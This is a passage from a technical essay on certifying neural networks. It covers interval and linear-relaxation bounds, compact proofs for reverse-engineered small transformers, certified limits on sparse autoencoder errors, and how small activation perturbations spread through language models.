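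| Training method | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, no intervals (PGD) | 2/255 | 81.2% | not given | 0.001 |
| Weak interval penalty (IBP-R) | 2/255 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| Intervals for a smaller box (SABR) | 2/255 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| Intervals for the full box (IBP) | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
| Altered images, no intervals (PGD) | 8/255 | 69.3% | not given | 0.007 |
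| Weak interval penalty (IBP-R) | 8/255 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| Intervals for a smaller box (SABR) | 8/255 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| Intervals for the full box (IBP) | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

PGD trains the network on the most harmful altered images that an attack can find. For the smaller change, this network's intervals are about 1,000 times too wide, even though it has only four layers. Training on the full box makes the intervals nearly exact but reduces accuracy by 18 percentage points for the smaller change and 27 for the larger one.

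For the smaller change, the network trained with a weak interval penalty has higher accuracy and higher certified accuracy than the one trained on the full box, though its intervals are about 30 times too wide. This is possible because the certified accuracies come from verifiers much more precise than interval propagation. Mao and colleagues took the accuracy figures for the weak penalty from earlier work and certified the SABR and IBP networks themselves. For the larger change, the networks with nearly exact intervals have the highest certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues conclude that very tight intervals aren't generally necessary for robustness. Still, interval training usually beats training with more precise bounds, and Mao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more precise bounds are harder to optimize.

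Interval training can also get stuck when the boxes are too large. In one run by Morawiecki and colleagues, the ordinary test error quickly fell to 20%, while the interval bound on the error under attack stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. When they added the size of the boxes in every hidden layer to the training loss, the bound fell steadily.

Depth makes this training harder. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on the full box and found that certified accuracy on the training set peaked at 7 layers. Widening a 7-layer network to as much as 16 times its standard width kept improving the result, but by smaller and smaller amounts. This fits their theory, in which the tightness of a random network falls exponentially with depth but only as 1/√n with width n. Newhouse and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they capped the weight norms of their transformers.

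### Keeping track of how neurons vary together

We can avoid the wrapping effect by not drawing a new box after every layer. Affine arithmetic assigns a variable between −1 and 1 to each input and writes every neuron as a formula in these variables. In the rotation example, let the inputs be t₁ and t₂. After the first layer, the neurons are (t₁ − t₂)/√2 and (t₁ + t₂)/√2. After the second, the first neuron is −t₂, because the t₁ terms cancel. After eight layers it is t₁ again, and its limits are exactly −1 and 1. Linear layers cause no error, because we compute limits from the formulas only when we need them.

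A ReLU also adds no error if its input is positive throughout the region, since the output then equals the input, or negative throughout, since the output is then 0. An undetermined ReLU, whose input can have either sign, has no exact linear formula. We can replace it with a line plus a new variable that covers the difference. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is always within 1/4 of z/2 + 1/4, so we write the output as z/2 + 1/4 + t/4, where t is a new variable between −1 and 1. This encloses every possible output, but it treats t as independent of z, although z determines t.

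Krukowski and colleagues tested affine arithmetic on image classifiers, using inputs near the boundary between two classes. For their medium and large networks, the affine bounds were close to the range of outputs from 1,000 random inputs in the same region. The true range lies between these two, so both must be nearly exact. Interval arithmetic often showed only that a probability was between 0 and 1, which is true of any probability. The amount of computation affine arithmetic needs depends on the input, since every undetermined ReLU adds a variable. Doubleton arithmetic, a related method that multiplies full matrices, gave nearly identical bounds but was already too slow for a small network on CIFAR-10.

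Most current verifiers instead use linear relaxations, in methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods step by step. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The output is then at or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and at or above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. To bound a later neuron, the method works backwards, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs.

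In the example f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron lies below 1.5x + 1.5 and the second lies above 2αx. Therefore

f(x) ≤ (1.5 − 2α)x + 1.5.

With α = 0 the upper limit is 3, the same as for intervals. With α = 1 it is 2, and with α = 3/4 it is 1.5. The best lower limit is −1. The range from −1 to 1.5 is half as wide as the interval range but still 2.5 times as wide as the true range. DeepPoly chooses a slope of 0 or 1 by a simple rule. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final limit.

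This precision requires more computation. The method works back to the input separately for each layer, so a 32-layer network requires 528 layer steps instead of 32, and α-CROWN repeats them every time it adjusts the slopes. The method also stores a row of coefficients for every neuron it bounds.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits this calculation across two graphics processors to save memory, which requires using intervals for some hidden layers. In tests on standard digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, this change did not affect the final bounds for the two-layer network, but it shifted them by up to 5.6 for the four-layer network and by up to 792 for the six-layer network. Using intervals for even some of the layers therefore made the bounds much worse after a few more layers.

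The way we describe the input region can also cause wrapping. Le and colleagues verified a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. An error in the receiver's phase estimate rotates all the received numbers by the same unknown angle, but giving each number its own interval allows them to rotate by different angles. They added the rotation to the network as an extra first layer, so only the two numbers that describe the rotation needed intervals. This lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error by up to 41%.

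### What goes wrong at undetermined ReLUs

Linear relaxations are exact when the sign of every ReLU's input is determined over the region, so all their looseness comes from ReLUs whose input sign is undetermined. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) measure this looseness by the area of the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between its input bounds l and u. This shape is a triangle with area −l · u/2, so doubling both bounds quadruples the area.

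The limits l and u come from earlier relaxations, so looseness in one layer widens the limits in the next. Wider limits leave more ReLUs undetermined, which makes the next layer even looser. Chiu and colleagues report that larger input regions cause the same problem, because the number of undetermined neurons grows quickly and the relaxations get worse. For the regions and networks common in the research literature, Mao and colleagues report that only about 1% of neurons are undetermined.

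Even with the best slopes, some error remains because the lines for a ReLU layer must be valid for the whole box around its inputs. Although the formulas track how neurons depend on the network's input, that box includes combinations of values that no network input produces. According to Chiu and colleagues, α-CROWN already finds the best possible linear bound for such a box, so further improvement requires a better shape. They use the tilted set that the previous layer's matrix produces. On five image classifiers not trained to have small Lipschitz constants, with input changes limited by their Euclidean length, this improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

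Verifiers can also split the problem into cases. In the example, the two cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0 determine the sign of both ReLUs, and the limits of 0 and 1 are then exact. This method, called branch and bound, decides every case given enough time, but each undetermined ReLU can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce about 10¹⁵. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, a single graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once.

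### What sizes of network can be verified

Le and colleagues state that the best verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters. For example, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters and 19 convolutional layers. Each proof covers only a small region of inputs, typically all slightly altered versions of one image.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 tasks, with α,β-CROWN in first place. The largest network, with 138 million parameters, appears in 18 tasks, some of which change only a single pixel. Its inclusion doesn't mean that any tool solved all 18.

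The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of tasks includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. A set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 weights each, yet the original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Another set is made by rewriting a network as an equivalent one with more undetermined ReLUs, which makes it harder to prove things about the same function.

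Ladner and colleagues also give results for classifiers trained to be easy to certify. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network has an accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A wider version has a higher accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The verifier couldn't decide within 1,000 seconds whether the wider network's answer was stable for 14.33% of the test images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. The wider network might therefore be more robust, but nobody has shown this.

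Certified limits can be close to observed errors when training keeps the bounds small. Le and colleagues trained their radio decoder with a penalty on the product of its spectral norms, which reduced the product bound from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1 to 0.08. A limit above 1 is vacuous because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. In tests with real radio hardware, the worst observed error was 0.082, compared with a certified limit of 0.128.

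Verified transformers are much smaller. The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. They are shallow and narrow by design, and they use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. The transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

The competition also has a language task, based on requests to chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights sorts these lists into two classes. The tools must prove that the classifier gives the correct answer throughout a box containing several rewordings of a sentence. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model.

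## How well do such bounds work on a network that has been reverse-engineered?

The bounds in the last section use only a network's weights. Researchers who also understand how a network works can exactly compute the part they understand and apply worst-case bounds only to the rest, which should be much smaller. Gross and colleagues used this approach to prove lower limits on the accuracy of their transformers that name the largest of four numbers. The average limit was 95% when they computed most of the network exactly, but about 30% when they used the bounds that took the least compute on the leftover part of the attention scores, even though that part has almost no effect on the network.

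### The network and its explanation

Each of the 151 networks has one attention layer and no other hidden layers. It represents every number as a vector with 32 entries and gives its answer at the last of the four positions. Training used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of the possible ones.

Three computations contribute to the 64 output scores. The attention matrix determines how much the last position attends to each of the four numbers, given the last number. The copying matrix determines how much attending to a number adds to the score of each possible answer. The direct path lets the last number affect the scores without going through attention.

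Each step up in a number's value raises its attention score by about 1.24, almost regardless of the last number, which produces the 3.4-fold increase in attention described earlier. Attending to a number then raises that number's score as an answer by about 22 more than it raises the average score of the other answers. For numbers up to about 6, some wrong answer gets a larger boost than the right one, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

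### Compact proofs and pessimal ablation

A compact proof is a proof about a network's performance that takes much less computation than running the network on every input. The proofs of Gross and colleagues have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. Nearly all the length is in the second part, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

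The shortest valid calculation always returns a lower bound of 0 on accuracy, which is vacuous. The longest runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs and returns the exact accuracy, which takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 140 trillion. A useful explanation of the network should give a bound close to the exact accuracy with far fewer operations. All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors of real computers to future work.

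The explanation covers only part of the network, so the calculation must also account for the rest. It uses pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained part with the most harmful values from a set that includes every value this part can actually take.

For example, an exact calculation would add the direct path's effect to the copying matrix's effect for every pair of last number and largest number. A proof can use fewer operations by finding the most that the direct path can favor any wrong answer and assuming that it always does so. But this can combine a last number that is harmful in one part of the calculation with a different last number that is harmful in another, although a real sequence has only one last number.

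The same problem arises whenever a proof minimizes a sum one term at a time. Suppose one term is k(y) and the other is −k(y), where k(y) ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate minima are 0 and −10, so the proof can only guarantee that the sum is at least −10. If one term varies mostly with y, the proof can move that term's average for each y into the other term before minimizing, which removes most of this gap. This change raised the average guarantee of one family of proofs from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

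### A proof that stays close to the true accuracy

The tightest of the compact proofs relies on attention computing a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other two are smaller than 50 and different from each other. If the network answers correctly when either of these two appears twice, it also answers correctly when each appears once. So the proof only needs to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

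The simplest version of this argument would give a guarantee of 0%, because it allows the network to put all its attention on the most harmful number, and a network that ignored the largest number would nearly always answer wrongly. Gross and colleagues proved a version that accounts for how softmax computes the weights from the scores. The remaining checks use the network's real attention scores and assume the worst order of the numbers.

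Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last number is 20. If the checks succeed for every value of the third number up to 48 but fail for 49, the proof counts all mixtures of numbers up to 48 as correct and does not certify mixtures that include 49. The number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which gives the cubic proof its name. The proof needs about 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953.

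The cubic proof also scales well with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, it takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% on average, while running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

Shorter proofs can't check each possible third number separately. They choose a gap, treat all numbers at least that far below the largest as equally harmful, and count every sequence with a closer number as wrong. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, a gap of 1 to 5 was usually enough, and counting the closer sequences as wrong lost about 6.9% of all inputs. These proofs need about 2 million (2²¹) operations, and the best of them guarantee an accuracy of 0.702 on average. Much of this loss comes from treating the smaller numbers more coarsely, before any approximation of the attention scores.

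### The leftover part of the attention scores

The attention matrix is a product of four matrices. The first turns the last number into a vector, and the second turns that vector into a query. The other two turn the number that receives the attention into a vector and then into a key. With v = 64 numbers and vectors of d = 32 entries, multiplying the four matrices takes about v²d operations (ignoring constant factors), or 131,000. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, it would take about 1.9 trillion.

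To avoid this, Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into large simple components and a leftover. The two matrices that turn numbers into vectors each have two simple components, and the other two matrices each have one. The product of all four then expands into 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 products. In 35 of these, at least one factor is a simple component, so the product can be computed exactly with little computation. The remaining product, of the four leftovers, is the error term that the proof has to bound.

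Softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row of the attention matrix, so the proof must bound the largest difference between two entries in a row of the error term. In the closely examined network, this difference is actually under 1.85. The network divides its raw scores by √32 ≈ 5.7 before the softmax, so increasing a number by 1 corresponds to a change of about 7 in the raw scores. The error term can therefore distort attention only about as much as changing a number by a quarter would, which is practically harmless.

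The table shows the true value and six upper limits on it. The third column converts each limit into steps of a number's value.

| How to compute the limit | Largest difference in a row | Steps in value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers | 1.85 | 0.3 | v²d |
| Row differences, one step, more components removed | 5.67 | 0.8 | vd² |
| Row differences, one step | 7.94 | 1.1 | vd² |
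| Spectral norm of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 | vd² |
| Product of the four spectral norms | 43 | 6 | vd² |
| Row differences, recursive | 97 | 14 | vd |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 | vd |

The spectral norm of the error term is just under 7.6. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with 1 in one position, −1 in another and 0 elsewhere gives the difference between those two entries in every row. This vector has length √2, so no difference can exceed √2 × 7.6 ≈ 10.7. This bound is nearly six times the largest actual difference because the spectral norm describes the direction the matrix stretches most, which can be spread over many entries, while a row difference involves only two. The product's singular values can be computed from its factors in about vd² operations, without writing out all its entries.

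The four leftovers have spectral norms of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Their product is about 30, and multiplying by √2 gives a bound of about 43. This is four times the bound from the whole product, because the top directions of the leftovers don't line up. The method also saves no time here, because finding the four norms takes about as long as finding the norm of the product.

The Frobenius norms, which take much less computation, are a bit over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and √2 times their product is 2,732. Each is about 2.6 to 2.9 times the corresponding spectral norm, because the leftovers look like random noise, which is spread over many directions. Over four matrices, these ratios multiply to about 60. The Frobenius norm of the multiplied-out error term is only about 12, so most of the excess comes from multiplying the separate norms.

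### Row differences, in one step and recursively

The best of the cheaper limits uses the row differences directly. For a product AB, the difference between entries i and j of row r is

(AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ = Aᵣ₁(B₁ᵢ − B₁ⱼ) + Aᵣ₂(B₂ᵢ − B₂ⱼ) + …,

so it is at most |Aᵣ₁| times the largest difference within row 1 of B, plus |Aᵣ₂| times the largest difference within row 2, and so on. For example, if a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (3, 1), that row of the product is (0, 0) and its true difference is 0. The method gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, because the absolute values prevent the two terms from canceling.

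In the one-step version, Gross and colleagues multiply some of the four leftover matrices exactly, until two matrices remain, and then apply the rule once. They never compute the full 64-by-64 table, so the amount of computation stays near vd². This gives a bound of 7.94, and removing the two largest components from all four matrices beforehand lowers it to 5.67.

The recursive version applies the rule at every multiplication, so it never multiplies two matrices exactly. It needs only about vd operations, roughly the number of weights. But its limit is 97, about 52 times the true value, because it takes absolute values at each stage, just as layerwise interval bounds do. Terms with random signs mostly cancel, and taking absolute values prevents this. Adding 32 numbers of size 1 with random signs typically gives about √32 ≈ 5.7, while adding their absolute values gives 32. Three successive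 sums of this kind could overestimate the result by a factor of up to 5.7³ ≈ 180. The actual factor is smaller because the real entries differ in size and the comparison is between largest values.

### Effect on the guaranteed accuracy

The cheaper limits lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. These are averages over all 151 networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
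| Run every input | 0.999 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic proof | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Shorter proof, exact attention scores | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| One-step limit on the attention error | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Recursive limit on the attention error | 0.316 | 2²¹ |
| One-step limit, cheap limit on the direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ |
| Recursive limit, cheap limit on the direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ |

Replacing the exact attention scores with the one-step limit lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points, but using the recursive limit instead lowers it by another 36. In the closely examined network, the guarantee is 0.784 with the one-step limit. It falls to 0.635 when the proof also uses a limit on the direct path that takes less compute, and to 0.293 when the recursive limit then replaces the one-step limit.

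We should expect a guarantee of about 0.3. With a limit of 97, the proof must allow for an error of 14 steps in value in the attention scores, so it can't show that the network attends to 50 rather than 40. If it needs every smaller number to be at least 17 below the largest, to leave some room for the other errors, it covers about (48/64)⁴ ≈ 32% of all sequences. With the Frobenius limit, the possible error is 390 steps, but two numbers between 0 and 63 differ by at most 63. The proof then couldn't rule out attention going to any of the numbers, so it would establish almost nothing.

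Relying on singular values alone for the attention error also lowered the average guarantee from 0.675 to 0.284. Doing so for the direct path lowered the guarantee to about 3 in a million, or 57 of the nearly 17 million inputs. These 57 are probably most of the 64 sequences made of four equal numbers, for which attention can't cause an error.

In this small network, the bounds that take less computation hardly shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid multiplying out the copying matrix, which takes about v²d operations in all the shorter proofs, so the total stays near 2 million operations. The savings on the attention matrix would matter only if the vocabulary were large and someone found a similar shortcut for the copying matrix.

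### Errors without a pattern

Gross and colleagues call this difficulty "compounding structureless errors". An error term is structureless if nobody can find a pattern in it simpler than the numbers themselves. The entries of the four leftover matrices are roughly normally distributed. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers of the same sizes, the largest row difference of the product averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real network. The real value is about four standard deviations above the random average, but the difference is negligible next to a bound of 97.

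If the leftovers had a pattern, a proof could use it. For instance, if every query ignored the directions in which the keys vary, the product would have to be small. If the leftovers are noise, each entry of the product is small because thousands of positive and negative terms happen to cancel, and the only known way to establish this is to add them up. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't compound from one layer to the next. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic arguments about the typical case.

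Proofs also got tighter when the explanation fitted the network better. Among proofs that keep only the largest component of the attention matrix, the guarantees were higher for networks in which that component dominated more. In the version that uses singular values, the degree of dominance explained about 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. Gross and colleagues therefore regard a weak guarantee as a sign of gaps in the explanation. For the attention error I think this is only partly right, because the guarantee also depends on the bounding method. The same error term can give a guarantee of 0.675 or 0.316, depending on how many operations the proof may use.

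The study is strong evidence that worst-case bounds that take little compute can lose most of a guarantee even in a favorable case, where a single component dominates the attention matrix. But each network has only one layer, so the study measures how errors compound over four matrices within that layer, not over depth. The researchers could also multiply the matrices out and find that the error term was tiny. A proof for a deep network may not have this option, because there is no single matrix product to compute when nonlinear layers lie between the matrices.

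### Later proofs on other small networks

Several later studies have turned explanations into proofs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements. In the main example, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Two earlier research groups had given incompatible explanations of such networks, one that they multiply matrices representing the rearrangements, and the other that they sort rearrangements into certain subsets.

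Wu and colleagues found that each network learned small sets of vectors that the rearrangements permute. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Under their explanation, the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the rearrangements that undo x and y. For every input pair, this combination leaves all objects in place when z is correct, and the wrong answers give the 119 other rearrangements. An idealized network that follows the explanation exactly therefore has the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

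Their proof builds the idealized network from the explanation, then finds a lower limit on its margin and an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. It counts an input as correct when the margin is too large for this difference to overcome, much as in the test √2·Δ < margin. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the trained networks. Using only the two earlier explanations, Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee.

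For the remaining 55% of networks, the guarantee was below 95%. This could mean that the explanation misses something in those networks or that the bound on the difference is too loose. These networks have one hidden layer, so an error in that layer passes only through the output matrix.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) concerns networks that add numbers on a circle, as hours add on a clock. Researchers had already explained most of such a network, but they treated the layer of ReLU neurons as a black box or listed its output for every input. According to the paper, this layer performs numerical integration, approximating an integral by a sum over its neurons. Wu and colleagues report that this explanation lets them bound the network's error in linear time, whereas the number of input pairs grows with the square of the number of possible values. The study extends compact proofs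 to ReLU layers, which the networks of Gross and colleagues don't have, but it also covers only small networks trained on one arithmetic task.

Compact proofs can also be used to compare explanations, as with the rearrangement networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judged compact proofs and three other methods, including sparse autoencoders, by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy. They concluded that compact proofs are promising because they take many of these criteria into account. The proofs don't have to cover a large network for this purpose. If two explanations cover the same small network, the one that gives a tighter guarantee in fewer operations is better, although the result still depends on how well someone has turned each explanation into a proof.

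*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for some behavior. It guarantees that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. It also guarantees agreement under patching, where a researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with any values from a continuous range. This amounts to pessimal ablation over a limited set. In experiments on image models, the circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those found by standard methods. The guarantees hold within the chosen region, whereas Gross and colleagues bound the accuracy over all possible inputs.

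None of these studies proves a guarantee over all inputs for a reverse-engineered network with several layers. In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross called such noise the biggest obstacle and said that some projects he was advising were testing whether further training could suppress it enough to make proofs possible.

### The error of a sparse autoencoder in a language model

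Language models are too large for the methods above, and researchers usually explain them with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features, chosen from a much larger set. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations is its error term. A related tool, the transcoder, imitates one of the model's feedforward layers (the layers of neurons between attention layers), and its error term is the difference between its output and that layer's output.

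Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed certified limits on both kinds of error in GPT-2 and other language models. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, take activations that these changes produce at a given layer, and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. They then search for the smallest limit δ for which a verifier can prove that no entry of the error term exceeds δ anywhere in this set. They also run attacks that look for activations with a large error. The true worst case lies between the largest error the attacks find and the smallest δ the verifier can prove.

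For layer 1 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved a bound below 1 for the sparse autoencoder. The bounds are larger in later layers, but so are the errors that the attacks find, so the increase isn't just a weakness of the verifier. They conclude that the explanations become less faithful in later layers, arguably too unfaithful to interpret. I'm less sure of this, since δ is an absolute bound, so part of the increase could come from larger activations in later layers. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation rather than copy their input.

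They then trained the sparse autoencoder of layer 6 further with a loss that includes the certified limits, similar to interval training. This lowered the certified limit by about 90% and reduced the number of active features by 81%, to about 14 on average. Yet of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, they could still prove only two or three to stay among the strongest throughout the set. They attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next word for 21% of sentences when one word is replaced by a synonym.

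These limits concern the error at one layer, not its effect on the model's answer. Ladner and Althoff state that current verifiers can't handle the full model, so they build the set of activations separately at each layer instead of carrying the set of possible sentences through the network. The guarantee covers the convex hull but not necessarily every rewording, because the activations of a synonym combination they didn't compute could fall outside the hull. They outline a plan for following the set through all the layers but haven't carried it out for a language model.

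I found no study that bounds the worst-case effect of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error on a language model's output scores, though researchers have measured the effect on ordinary text. A rough calculation shows why limiting the error at one layer would not be enough. If each of the 768 entries of the error can be as large as 1, the error's length can reach √768 ≈ 28. If each of the ten blocks after layer 1 could stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1.5, which is probably optimistic for a real transformer, the product bound would allow the scores to move by about 1,600. The test √2·Δ < margin would then need a margin of nearly 2,300.

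## How far do small errors actually travel in trained language models?

To measure how far an error travels, researchers run a language model on a text, change its activations at one layer, and let the later layers compute as usual. They then compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones, usually using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Most of these experiments change the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every transformer block adds its output to.

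### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on texts of ten tokens. Just before the second block, they rotated the last token's activation vector toward a random direction without changing its length. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 2·sin(20°) ≈ 68% of its length. If each of the 11 remaining blocks could stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product bound would allow this disturbance to grow to 59 times the length of the activation vector.

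An activation plateau is a region around an activation where small perturbations barely change the model's predictions. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus only around activations from real text. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and several models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After the first layer, they replaced the last token's activation with points on the straight line between the two prompts' activations. The output typically stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped near the middle of the line, and then stayed close to that of the second. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. In randomly initialized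 models, the output changed at an almost constant rate along the line.

It also changed at an almost constant rate between very similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". So plateaus don't protect against every small change. Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026).

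Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus* that every layer of GPT-2 Large makes the plateaus a little flatter and the jump between them a little steeper. When they froze the outputs of the feedforward layers, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect. They also measured the Jacobians of the feedforward layers, the matrices that describe how strongly each layer responds to a tiny change at a given point. These matrices were small on the plateaus and large at the jump, and their effects roughly multiplied from layer to layer. So the compounding that the product bound allows does occur in a real language model, but in a narrow zone that activations from ordinary text mostly fall outside.

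### Following a disturbance through the layers

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added tiny random disturbances to the input embeddings of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. At every layer, the Jacobians of both the attention layer and the feedforward layer had a spectral norm above 1, so each could amplify some disturbance. But the added disturbances grew quickly only in the first few layers, then leveled off in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. They report the same pattern in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters.

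In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. This is evidence against a threshold below which errors vanish, at least in this model.

Jaca and colleagues also let the model continue writing, always choosing the most probable token. The disturbed and undisturbed runs usually produced identical text for a while, and the distance between their activations could even shrink. Once the two runs chose different tokens, the texts diverged quickly. The disturbance was too small to change the most probable token at most positions, but large enough when the top two tokens were nearly tied. Longer answers are more likely to include such a near tie. If an error changes one token in 1,000, a 2,000-token answer stays the same only about 14% of the time.

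*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports stronger damping for vectors added to the residual stream. Over the following layers, the angle between the disturbed and original activations shrank toward zero, and the component along the added vector decayed exponentially. That decay alone would be weak evidence, since a disturbance can change direction without getting shorter, but the angle accounts for changes in every direction.

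Not all models damp errors this way. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) introduced typos into the input of five models and compared the activations at each layer with those for the clean text. Some models absorbed the early differences by the middle layers. In others the differences compounded toward the output, more strongly in larger models of the same family. A typo is a larger and less random change than the others above, and it replaces tokens, so these results may reflect how models read damaged text more than how small internal errors travel.

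### The error of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x by a sum of a few feature directions, SAE(x). The reconstruction error is x − SAE(x).

Gurnee (2024) replaced activations x in GPT-2 small with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions, SAE(x), and compared the effect with that of random points at the same distance from x. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed that reconstructions have a larger effect than random points, but found that the comparison depends heavily on how the random direction is chosen.

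Gurnee's random directions were equally likely to point anywhere, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew two random vectors from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations and used their difference as the direction. At layer 6, over about 2 million tokens, a disturbance in such a direction changed the predictions about as much as a reconstruction error of the same length. At other layers, the two effects often matched less closely.

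Sparse autoencoders therefore may not make unusually harmful errors, but the result is less reassuring about errors in general. Arora and colleagues found that noise spread equally in all directions died out in an image classifier, and such noise also has little effect in GPT-2. An error that resembles the difference between two real activations has a considerably larger effect.

The length of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. Some sparse autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations, and they leave long reconstruction errors that hardly affect the output. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled these errors up, the predictions changed little until the length reached about 50, and then changed rapidly. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024)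 also reports Lindsey's finding that removing a feature harms the model significantly more than doubling it, although the two changes have the same length and opposite directions. A layerwise bound uses only the length, so it has to allow the same effect for both.

Reconstruction errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. A proof could in principle use the predictable half, unlike the noise-like leftovers in the small networks of Gross and colleagues. The paper also shows that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, so an average over many tokens may hide texts that the explanation covers badly.

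### Replacing several layers at once

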